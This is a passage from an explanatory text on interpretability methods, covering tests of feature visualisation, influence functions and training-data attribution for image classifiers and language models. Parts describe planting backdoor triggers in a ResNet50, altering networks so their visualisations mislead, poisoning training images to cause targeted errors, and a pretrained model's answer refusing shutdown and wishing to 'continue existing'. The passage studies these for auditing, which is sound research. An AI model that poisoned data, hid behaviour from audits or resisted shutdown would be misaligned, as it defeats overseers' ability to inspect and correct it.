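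*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had more success by using a program to take the test. The program measures how similar each of the two photographs is to the reference images and picks the closer one. Its choices matched people's for the early layers of a ResNet50 but were less accurate for later ones. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) then presented a fully automatic score that correlates well with the human results. Another version of the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describes a new experiment with people that supported the score's predictions. According to the accompanying web page, the score also reproduces the human ranking of the networks from 2023.

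*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead computes how clear the common theme of a unit's example images is, and whether the examples contain several unrelated themes. In user studies these measures often did better than the human participants. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks (the family that includes GoogLeNet and ResNet) usually scored lower, whereas the 2023 experiment found no such link. The two studies measure different things, since a set of photographs can have an obvious theme without helping anyone predict the unit's response to an ordinary image.

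An automatic score has the same weaknesses as the test it imitates. If people can pass the test by matching grass with grass, a program can too. Researchers also hope to train networks to score well, but the score's agreement with human raters was measured on networks that had not been trained this way, and it might not hold for networks that have.

### Ratings of newer pictures

The 2020 and 2021 experiments tested the 2017 method, and the 2023 study used an adapted version of it, so newer methods might do better. One newer method, VITAL, matches a picture's activations to those of real images. Görgün and colleagues report that people in their user study found VITAL's pictures more understandable than those of earlier methods.

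Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which draws many images from a diffusion model, with MACO and DiffExplainer in a small blinded test. For each of 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder, they showed four people and two AI models four images from each method. The raters described what the images had in common and rated their clarity from 1 to 4. Both the people and the AI models gave the new method the highest ratings, and their descriptions of its images agreed more closely.

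These results are encouraging for those who defend the pictures as a source of hypotheses, because the pictures need to be clear and lead different people to the same idea. But raters can agree on a wrong description, and we can't tell from a clarity rating whether what they see comes from the unit or from the diffusion model.

### Finding a planted trigger

In the two-photograph task, running the network gives the correct answer for each pair, but there is no such answer to the broader question of what a unit detects. If one person says "dog fur" and another says "the tops of dogs' heads", nobody has an authoritative description to compare them with.

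Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting flaws, known to security researchers as trojans or backdoors. They retrained a ResNet50 on data that included a small number of altered or relabelled images, so that the network learned to connect a trigger with a wrong answer. Because they chose the trigger, they knew what a correct interpretation would be. Researchers later used the same idea to test auditors of language models, planting objectives instead of triggers.

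There were 12 triggers of three kinds. Some were small patches, such as a smiley sticker that made the network answer "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases. Some were visual styles, such as giving the whole image the texture of elephant skin, which always produced "ice cream". The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada" 30.8% of the time. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so the problem would be hard to detect with an ordinary test set.

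Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to compute images that should reveal each trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trigger, participants picked from a list of eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half of the time, and none worked for visual styles. People who saw the images from all nine methods scored best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

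The way the image was represented made a large difference to what people could learn from feature visualisation. The Fourier version was among the worst methods, but visualising the same output unit with a small network that draws the image was among the best, along with methods adapted from research on adversarial attacks. Pictures of inner units linked to the wrong answer were less useful than pictures of the output unit itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger activates a pattern across many units, and that pictures of individual units add distractions.

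In some ways the test was easier than a real audit. Planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so natural flaws may be harder to find. The researchers also knew which of the 1,000 classes the trigger led to and aimed the methods at it, but an auditor looking for unknown flaws would not know where to aim. And because people chose from a list of eight options, they only had to recognise the trigger. Anyone with such a list could try each trigger on the network without using the pictures.

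Even so, this experiment is the closest to how defenders of the pictures want to use them, and its results are more favourable to the pictures than those of the other experiments. A success rate below one half would be too low for a final conclusion but can be high enough to suggest hypotheses. If three out of ten people who see a picture guess "fork", someone can add forks to a few hundred photographs and see how the network responds. Wrong guesses only lead to some extra tests. Photographs also lose their advantage here, because searching a dataset can't reveal a trigger it doesn't contain.

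### Whether pictures and photographs take the same path

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested the pictures without human observers. If a picture generated for the class "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

They took pictures of the output units of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, because it is clear what each output unit should respond to. For each layer they compared the activations from two images using a rank correlation, which is high when the same units are the most active in both. They then put the result on a scale with two reference points:

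score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

Here s_picture is the average similarity between a class's picture and photographs of that class, s_same is that between two photographs of the same class, and s_different is that between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.6 between two cat photographs, 0.4 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.45 between the cat picture and a cat photograph. The score is (0.45 − 0.4)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.25, so the picture is only a quarter of the way from an unrelated photograph to another photograph of a cat.

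The score was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where it was near zero, a picture of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as a photograph of something else. Differences in early layers might be harmless, since they could come from odd colours or leftover static. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that the middle layers supposedly detect parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain parts of a cat.

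This is a serious problem for anyone who follows a picture through the network to learn how it processes photographs. It matters less when the picture is used only to form a hypothesis about what a unit responds to. A picture that looks like a cat suggests that the unit responds to cats, which can be true even if the picture activated the unit by an unusual route. The test also covered only one network and the 2017 recipe. VITAL would probably score better, but it adjusts its pictures to produce realistic activations in several layers, which is similar to what the test measures, so a good score would be weaker evidence than the same score from a method without that aim.

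Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, while its behaviour on natural images barely changes.

### What the highest point reveals about a function

*Don't trust your eyes* also gives a mathematical argument about what any picture of this kind can guarantee. It treats a unit as a function f that takes an image x and gives an activation. It assumes a perfect visualisation, which gives us the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations. The aim is to determine how well we can then predict f(x) for some other image.

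We can always ignore what the pictures show and guess the value halfway between the highest and lowest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for most kinds of function no strategy can guarantee anything better. For any rule that turns pictures into predictions, and any unit we apply it to, there is another unit of the same kind with exactly the same pictures for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range.

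For example, suppose a unit has a single input a, between 0 and 1, and its activation is lowest at a = 0, where it is 0, and highest at a = 1, where it is 1. If we know that the unit's graph is a straight line, its activation at a = 0.5 must be 0.5. If we know only that the activation never falls as a increases, it could rise sharply near a = 0.1 or stay low until a = 0.9. The activation at a = 0.5 could then be close to 1 or close to 0, and the pictures would be the same in both cases.

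The result covers neural networks in general, networks trained in the usual way, functions made of flat pieces joined together, and functions that never fall as their inputs rise. For any of these, the pictures can't even guarantee that we can tell whether a new image's activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. The pictures are always sufficient only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. If we know that a unit's activation changes slowly enough as the image changes, we can at least use the pictures to tell which of the two extremes is nearer.

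The pictures can fail to distinguish even simple weighted sums once there are two inputs. Let a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and compare a unit that computes 0.9a + 0.1b with one that computes 0.1a + 0.9b. Both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their pictures are identical, but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Limiting the length of the input fixes this case, because the ratio of the weights can then be recovered from the picture. It isn't enough for more complicated units. Under the same limit, a unit that computes 3a and one that computes the larger of 3a and 2.9b both have their highest activation at (1, 0).

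These theorems show that a misleading case always exists, but not how often trained networks produce one. The 82% score in the first experiment shows that people can learn something from the pictures in practice. The theorems also assume that we have only the pictures, which defenders reject. Geirhos and colleagues end up close to the defenders' position. They recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always together with other methods. They add that photographs are not a perfectly safe check either, because a network can be manipulated to make them misleading. Running the network on new inputs is a more direct check. In the example with two inputs, a single measurement at (1, 0) is enough to tell the two units apart.

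## Estimating what one training example did: influence functions on image classifiers

Influence functions estimate how much one training example contributed to a network's prediction, whereas feature visualisation shows what the trained network responds to. If a classifier mistakes a fish for a dog, the estimates might lead an engineer to a few mislabelled photographs in the training data. An influence estimate is a number that researchers can check by retraining the network, unlike a description of what a unit detects.

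### Leaving out one example

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is leave-one-out retraining. We train on all n examples and record the loss on a test example, which can be any input whose prediction we want to explain. Then we retrain without training example z and record the loss on the same test example. If the loss is higher without z, z helped the prediction, and if it is lower, z hurt it.

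Measuring influence by retraining takes a separate run for each training example, which quickly becomes impractical. *Influential Instances*, a textbook chapter, describes a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples. Retraining it without each example in turn would take almost three years, and ImageNet has 1.2 million images.

Influence functions, a shortcut for estimating the effect of one training example, come from statistics. Frank Hampel described the influence function in 1974, in work on estimates that withstand outliers, and from 1977 Dennis Cook studied how deleting one observation changes a linear regression. Statisticians in this field worked on small problems, such as one from 1980 with 24 examples and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to modern machine learning.

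### Deriving the formula

Let R(w) be the average loss over the training examples, and ŵ the weights at which it is lowest. Instead of removing z outright, we count it slightly more, by an amount ε, and look for the new best weights w(ε). These minimise

R(w) + ε · L(z, w).

1. At a minimum all slopes are zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient, this means ∇R(w(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, w(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The result is H · dw/dε + ∇L(z, ŵ) = 0, where H is the Hessian of R.
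3. Solve for the movement of the weights: dw/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, ŵ).
4. Multiply by the gradient of the test example's loss, which converts a movement of the weights into a change in that loss:

influence of z = −∇L(z_test, ŵ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, ŵ).

The raised T means we multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the products. Each training example has weight 1/n in the average loss, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The predicted change in the test loss is therefore the influence times −1/n.

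The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss by listing how fast each slope in the gradient changes as each weight changes. Removing z can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but it barely moves them in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move there would greatly increase the loss on the other training examples.

We can check the formula on a model that is a single number w, trained on the examples 1, 2 and 6 with loss ½(w − z)² for each example z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The slope of the average loss rises by 1 whenever w rises by 1, so H = 1 and dw/dε = 3. Removing the 6 means ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that w changes by −1. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

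The formula predicts the correct direction of the change but underestimates its size, because it extends a straight line from the current weights while the true answer follows a curve. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. If the list contains ten copies of each number, removing one 6 changes the mean by −0.1034, and the formula predicts −0.1. With a hundred copies of each, the true change is −0.01003 and the prediction is −0.01. For the mean of n numbers, the prediction is always (n − 1)/n of the true change.

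The last step of the derivation works the same way. With the original three numbers, a test value of 0 has a loss of 4.5 and a slope of 3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the loss by 3 × (−1) = −3. The true change is −3.375.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a ResNet50 with 25.5 million weights, that is about 650 trillion entries, which makes the matrix too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by working with products Hv, where v is a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. They then find H⁻¹v from many such products, in one of two ways.

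The conjugate gradient method searches for the t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, because the minimum lies exactly at t = H⁻¹v. Each step passes through the whole training set. The faster, stochastic method starts from t = v and repeats

t ← v + t − Ht,

estimating Ht from one random training example at a time. With a single weight, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the right answer is 2, and the exact steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The method requires scaling the loss so that no curvature is above 1.

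Koh and Liang choose v to be the gradient of the test example. They do the slow part of the computation once per test example, and each training example then needs only its own gradient and one multiplication.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) loss. Neural networks usually violate this assumption because engineers stop training early and the loss can curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang address this with damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction.

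### Koh and Liang's tests

They first tested the formula where its assumptions hold, on logistic regression, a one-layer classifier whose loss is bowl-shaped. They trained it on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and picked a digit it got wrong. Then they removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones.

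The harder case was a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, so they used damping. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. They measured the real changes by removing one image at a time and training for another 30,000 steps from the existing weights, which is closer to what the formula describes than retraining from scratch.

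The formula failed for a classifier whose loss has a kink. The curvature is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't indicate how close an example is to the kink. Replacing the kink with a smooth bend, only for the influence calculation, raised the correlation to 0.95. Many networks have similar kinks because their units replace negative totals with zero.

Koh and Liang then compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish, each trained on 900 photographs per class. One was Inception v3, a deep network in which they trained only the last layer. The other was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. Both correctly classified a photograph of a clownfish, but for different reasons. For the support vector machine, the training images with the most similar pixels had the most influence, and among these, fish mostly helped the classification and dogs mostly harmed it.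 Pixel similarity mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful training images shared the distinctive features of clownfish, and some photographs of dogs were also among the most helpful.

This is a good illustration of what the method could reveal, but it uses only one test photograph. It is also the easy case for the formula, because training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression on fixed features.

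Koh and Liang ran a more convincing experiment, in which they used the formula to cause errors. They calculated changes to a training image's pixels, too small for a person to see, that would raise the loss on a chosen test image, and then retrained the last layer. Inception had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one training image per target made it misclassify 335 of the 591 (57%), and altering ten per target made it misclassify all but one. The experiment counted errors by retrained classifiers, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone measures agreement between two sets of numbers.

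Koh and Liang tested the search for mislabelled data on emails rather than images. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, a mix of spam and non-spam, and trained a logistic regression. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, which is the effect of an example on its own loss. A wrongly labelled email should rank high, since the model would probably not predict its label without having trained on it. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking at random or starting with the highest training loss. The comparison with training loss matters more, because ranking by training loss takes almost no extra computation.

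They also deliberately skewed hospital data by removing 20 of the 24 children from a training set of about 20,000 patients. Three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital, and the trained model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such error, those four were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training patient. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 patient features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

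### Deeper networks

Koh and Liang had tested only one network trained in full, and it had just 2,616 weights. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They then removed each of the 40 most influential training images and continued training from the existing weights for 6% of the original number of steps.

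The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and real changes. This correlation is 1 if both give the training images the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. All these networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
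|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The decline from the small network to ResNet50 is clear, but the smaller differences could be due to chance. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, and 40 unrelated pairs typically produce a correlation of around 0.16, positive or negative, by chance.

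Weight decay helped on the tiny Iris dataset of flower measurements, where a one-layer network scored 0.97 with it and 0.51 without, but VGG13 and ResNet18 did better without it on CIFAR-10. In the small CNN, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with middling to low influence than for the most influential ones, the ones Koh and Liang had tested.

For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, possibly because there was no reliable effect to predict. When Basu and colleagues continued training for the same time without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. They suggest removing groups of images instead. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later re-examined the experiments and the validation methods in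 *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

### What the formula estimates well

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between the formula's estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the formula describes a small movement away from the trained ones. With a bowl-shaped loss both lead to the same place, but a network has many good solutions.
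- **Damping.** Adding λ to the curvature has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the trained weights.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, further training changes the network even when nobody removes an example, as happened on ImageNet.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line. In the example of the mean, this accounts for the entire gap between −1 and −1.5.
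- **Solver error.** The program only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

They measured each part of the disagreement by how much it changed the network's outputs, using 20 randomly chosen training examples per network. The starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the disagreement. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Basu and colleagues had found something similar on the Iris dataset, where computing the Hessian exactly improved the estimates only slightly.

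This suggests that the calculation works but estimates something other than the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained weights ŵ and finds the weights that minimise

D(w, ŵ) − (1/n) · L(z, w) + (λ/2) · |w − ŵ|².

D measures how far the predictions on the training set have moved from those of the trained network. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last one penalises changes to the weights. In words, the PBRF describes what happens if the network forgets z while otherwise changing as little as possible. Anyone can compute it by ordinary training on this objective, without the influence formula, so comparing the two is a fair test. On MNIST, the formula's predictions of test loss had these rank correlations with three possible targets:

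| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and so are not fragile. That is fair for some uses. An engineer looking for mislabelled images only needs a ranking that puts suspicious ones near the top. The conclusion is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether the network would have made a particular mistake without a particular photograph. That person needs the result of retraining, which the formula predicts no better than chance in the first column.

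### Scoring methods on groups of examples

Newer work mostly follows the suggestion to remove groups of examples. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, draw many random subsets of the training data, for example by leaving out a different 1% each time. They train a network on each subset and record its loss on a test example. They then calculate the rank correlation between these losses and the method's predictions, and average it over test examples.

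The score is "linear" because the prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members. Suppose a method estimates that removing images a, b, c and d would change a test loss by +0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and 0. It predicts +0.2 for removing a and b, +0.1 for c and d, and −0.1 for b and d. If the actual changes after retraining are +0.25, +0.02 and −0.05, the score is 1 because the predictions are in the right order, even though their sizes are wrong.

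Removing 1% of CIFAR-10's training images (500 images) has an effect that is much easier to detect than that of removing a single image. But errors in the estimates for individual images can cancel out in the sum, so a high score is only indirect evidence about the estimate for any one image. Adding up individual effects also fails for duplicates, because if the data contain two copies of an image, removing one may change nothing while removing both changes a lot.

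### Alternatives to the influence formula

**Gradient tracing** avoids the Hessian altogether. A training step on z moves the weights by −η · ∇L(z, w), so it lowers the test loss by about η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, adds up these amounts over all the steps that used z:

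TracIn = Σ η · ∇L(z_test, w)ᵀ · ∇L(z, w).

In practice the program computes the gradients only at a few saved copies of the weights, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes can make the estimate less accurate. TracIn measures what z contributed during training, rather than what would happen without it, so two copies of an image both get credit. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked the whole training set by self-influence. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. However, they computed influence functions for the last layer only, to keep the Hessian manageable, and did the same for TracIn.

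**Datamodels** estimate influence by training many networks on different subsets of the data, rather than deriving it from theory. For *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a network's margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong one) from which training images it saw. The predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on new random halves. Using the regressions, they also found that half of the test images could each be misclassified after removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the total) chosen for that test image. Each network took 17 seconds to train. A machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take it more than a week. TRAK, published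 by Sung Min Park and colleagues in 2023, makes the same kind of prediction with far less computation. It computes the gradient of every example in a few trained networks, compresses the gradients by random projection and makes its predictions from the compressed gradients.

**Differentiating through training** uses the same derivative as the influence formula but doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, treats the whole training run as one calculation from the example weights to the final test loss, and differentiates it by applying the chain rule backwards through every step. For example, suppose we estimate the mean of 1, 2 and 6 with a single training step of size 0.5, starting from w = 0. The average slope is −3, so training ends at 1.5. If we give the 6 zero weight, the average slope is −1 and training ends at 0.5, a change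 of −1. Differentiating through the step gives exactly −1, while the influence formula applied at w = 1.5 gives −1.5.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It did about as well on a language model. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because every network used the same initial weights and data order. MAGIC predicts the outcome of training with those specific settings, whereas TRAK is meant to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC's score also falls as the share of removed data grows towards 20%, because it too extrapolates linearly.

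For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes for this one. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, that single calculation can be used to estimate the effect of removing any subset of the training data. But explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than 100 days on one processor. The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. A simple fix is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out any effect the data had before then. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe.

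Methods that follow the training run can still be inaccurate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors of these methods, mainly SGD-influence, a relative of TracIn. They left one example out of one training step, finished the run as before and compared the real effect with the prediction. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. For a convolutional network on MNIST with a step size of 0.0001, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and real effects from 0.12 to 0.51. With a step size ten times larger, it rose only from 0.02 to 0.09. Large steps make the straight-line approximation worse, and the error builds up over the remaining steps, so these methods are least reliable for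 examples the network saw early in training.

### Random seeds

Even with the same training data, the loss on a given test image differs from one seed to the next. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction about retraining into two terms:

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between seeds.

A better method can reduce the first term. The second has nothing to do with the data, so no attribution method can remove it.

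This variance can hide the effect of a single example. Suppose that removing a photograph raises the loss on a test image by 0.01 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the photograph and one without it would be almost entirely noise. For the effect to be twice its standard error, we would need about 800 runs with the photograph and 800 without. The typical effect of one example shrinks as the dataset grows, so if the noise stays the same, the number of runs needed grows with the square of the dataset's size.

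MAGIC removes the variance by fixing the seed, so its result applies only to that run. With another seed, the same photograph could have a larger, smaller or opposite effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) warn in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the seed can significantly affect an example's influence. Averaging MAGIC's results over many seeds would give the typical effect, but would require repeating the calculation for each seed.

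An engineer investigating an error in a network already in use needs the answer for that network's own training run, which requires a record of its initial weights and the order of its data. Someone deciding whether to keep a photograph for the next network needs the average, because nobody knows how the next run will turn out.

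## Tracing a language model's outputs to its training data

When a chatbot asks not to be switched off, it may be repeating a passage from a novel, imitating many stories about robots, or combining things it learned from different texts. Influence functions could help tell these cases apart, because they estimate how much each training text raised the probability of a given output. But the largest language model discussed below has 52 billion weights, about 2,000 times as many as the image classifier ResNet50, and retraining it to check the estimates would be too expensive.

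Studies of this kind make three claims that are easy to confuse: that a training text resembles the output, for example by stating the same fact; that the text has a high influence score; and that changing the text before training changes what the model does. None of these guarantees the others. A model might have given the same answer without the text that states it, and an influence score can be wrong.

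### An affordable inverse Hessian

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to four of Anthropic's language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. They scored training text by its effect on the log-probability of a completion, such as a chatbot's answer to a prompt. The models had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so the scores don't cover fine-tuning, the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

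Koh and Liang's method for multiplying by the inverse Hessian often takes thousands of steps and must be rerun for every new output. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) instead fits an approximation once per model and reuses it for every output.

EK-FAC uses the simple structure of a layer's gradient. For a single token, the gradient for the weight between an input and a unit is a · g, where a is the input's activation and g is how fast the loss changes with the unit's total input. The approximation has four steps.

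1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own smaller Hessian.
2. For each layer, average the products of every pair of incoming activations in a table A, and the products of every pair of g's in a table S.
3. Assume that the a's and g's are unrelated. The curvature for any two weights is then an entry of A times an entry of S.
4. Use A and S to find directions that can be treated separately (their eigenvectors), and measure the average squared gradient along each direction. To multiply by the inverse, divide by these averages after adding some damping.

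A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries, while A and S have only a million each. The average squared gradient can stand in for the curvature because, for language models, it equals a standard approximation of the Hessian, provided the g's come from tokens sampled from the model.

Step 4 corrects an error in the older method, K-FAC, which stops at step 3. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two equally common tokens, one with a = 2 and g = 2 and the other with a = 0 and g = 0. The averages of a² and g² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 2 × 2 = 4. But the average of (a · g)² is 8, because a and g are large on the same token. EK-FAC computes this average directly and gets 8. In a real layer, EK-FAC is still an approximation because it ignores interactions between the directions.

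Grosse and colleagues included only the weights in the layers that process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. They checked the scores against the PBRF, which Bae and colleagues had proposed as a target in place of retraining. On small networks and the 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the slow solver did, and better than a plain product of gradients did. This supports the calculation, but it doesn't show that removing a high-scoring text would change a retrained model.

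It isn't clear how accurate the Hessian approximation needs to be. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) argues that more accurate approximations produce better attributions. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found no clear benefit from the correction in step 4 and used plain K-FAC.

### Choosing which texts to score

Even with EK-FAC, the program has to compute a gradient for every candidate text. Doing this for the whole training set would cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. A naive search would repeat the whole computation for every output. They tried two ways to reduce the cost.

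One way to compute influence for fewer texts is to preselect those that share tokens with the prompt and completion. A formula called TF-IDF scores each shared token, with rarer tokens scoring higher, and adds up the scores. In one version, a token that appears in 10 of a million documents scores about 11.5, and one that appears in half of them scores 0.7. This version keeps only the 10,000 texts with the highest totals for the influence computation.

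Filtering training texts by the words they share with the output works well for finding copied passages. But it misses texts that express the same idea in different words, and so misses cases where the model has generalised in an interesting way. The filter also makes outputs hard to compare, since their influential texts may differ because the filter selected different candidates for each.

The second way is to score many outputs at once. A training text's gradient is the same whichever output we want to explain, so the program computes it once and compares it with the compressed gradients of hundreds of outputs, which it keeps in memory. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, without any filter. This was only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some sequences with even more influence.

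### What influenced small and large models

For the smallest model, which had 810 million weights, the most influential texts mostly shared phrases with the output. In one example, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to "continue existing". The smallest model's top 20 texts contained similar phrases but had little to do with the topic; one was about whether an Israeli government had the right to continue existing. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

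Arithmetic showed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling hair clips, an influential text for the smallest model was a legal document about the clips on a lift cable, while worked mathematics problems were among the most influential texts for the largest model. Grosse and colleagues also translated two prompts and their completions into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts that influenced the original completions had almost no influence on the translated ones, but this influence grew with model size.

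The evidence for this trend combines high scores with resemblance judged by people reading the texts. The published lists also omit some highly ranked texts. Grosse and colleagues usually left out texts whose influence came from just a few tokens. These texts often seemed irrelevant, and the researchers did not know whether they were errors or real influences. For a few outputs, they showed the third or fourth remaining text because it was more interesting. This selection doesn't explain why small and large models differ, but it means readers can't assume the examples are typical of what the method returns.

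Influence was unevenly distributed, but no single text dominated. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7. For eight outputs examined in the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Most outputs therefore seem to draw on many texts. Famous quotations were an exception, since the 100 most influential texts all contained nearly the same passage.

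Grosse and colleagues also found that word order matters a great deal. They invented a first president of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much various new training sentences would help the model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with that name. Paraphrases helped as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" helped much less, and deleting the words about the presidency didn't reduce its influence, so that influence came from the name alone.

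Translation showed a similar effect. Texts with English followed by Mandarin influenced an English-to-Mandarin translation, but their influence scores fell when the order was reversed. Grosse and colleagues describe the fall as at least tenfold, though in the example they print it is about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. They suggest that a model's lower layers represent the words already in the text while its upper layers predict new ones, so an update to one set of layers doesn't carry over to the other. They also caution that influence functions describe small changes around the trained weights. A full training run might still teach a model to recall a fact in the reverse order.

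### Whether high-scoring texts contain the answer

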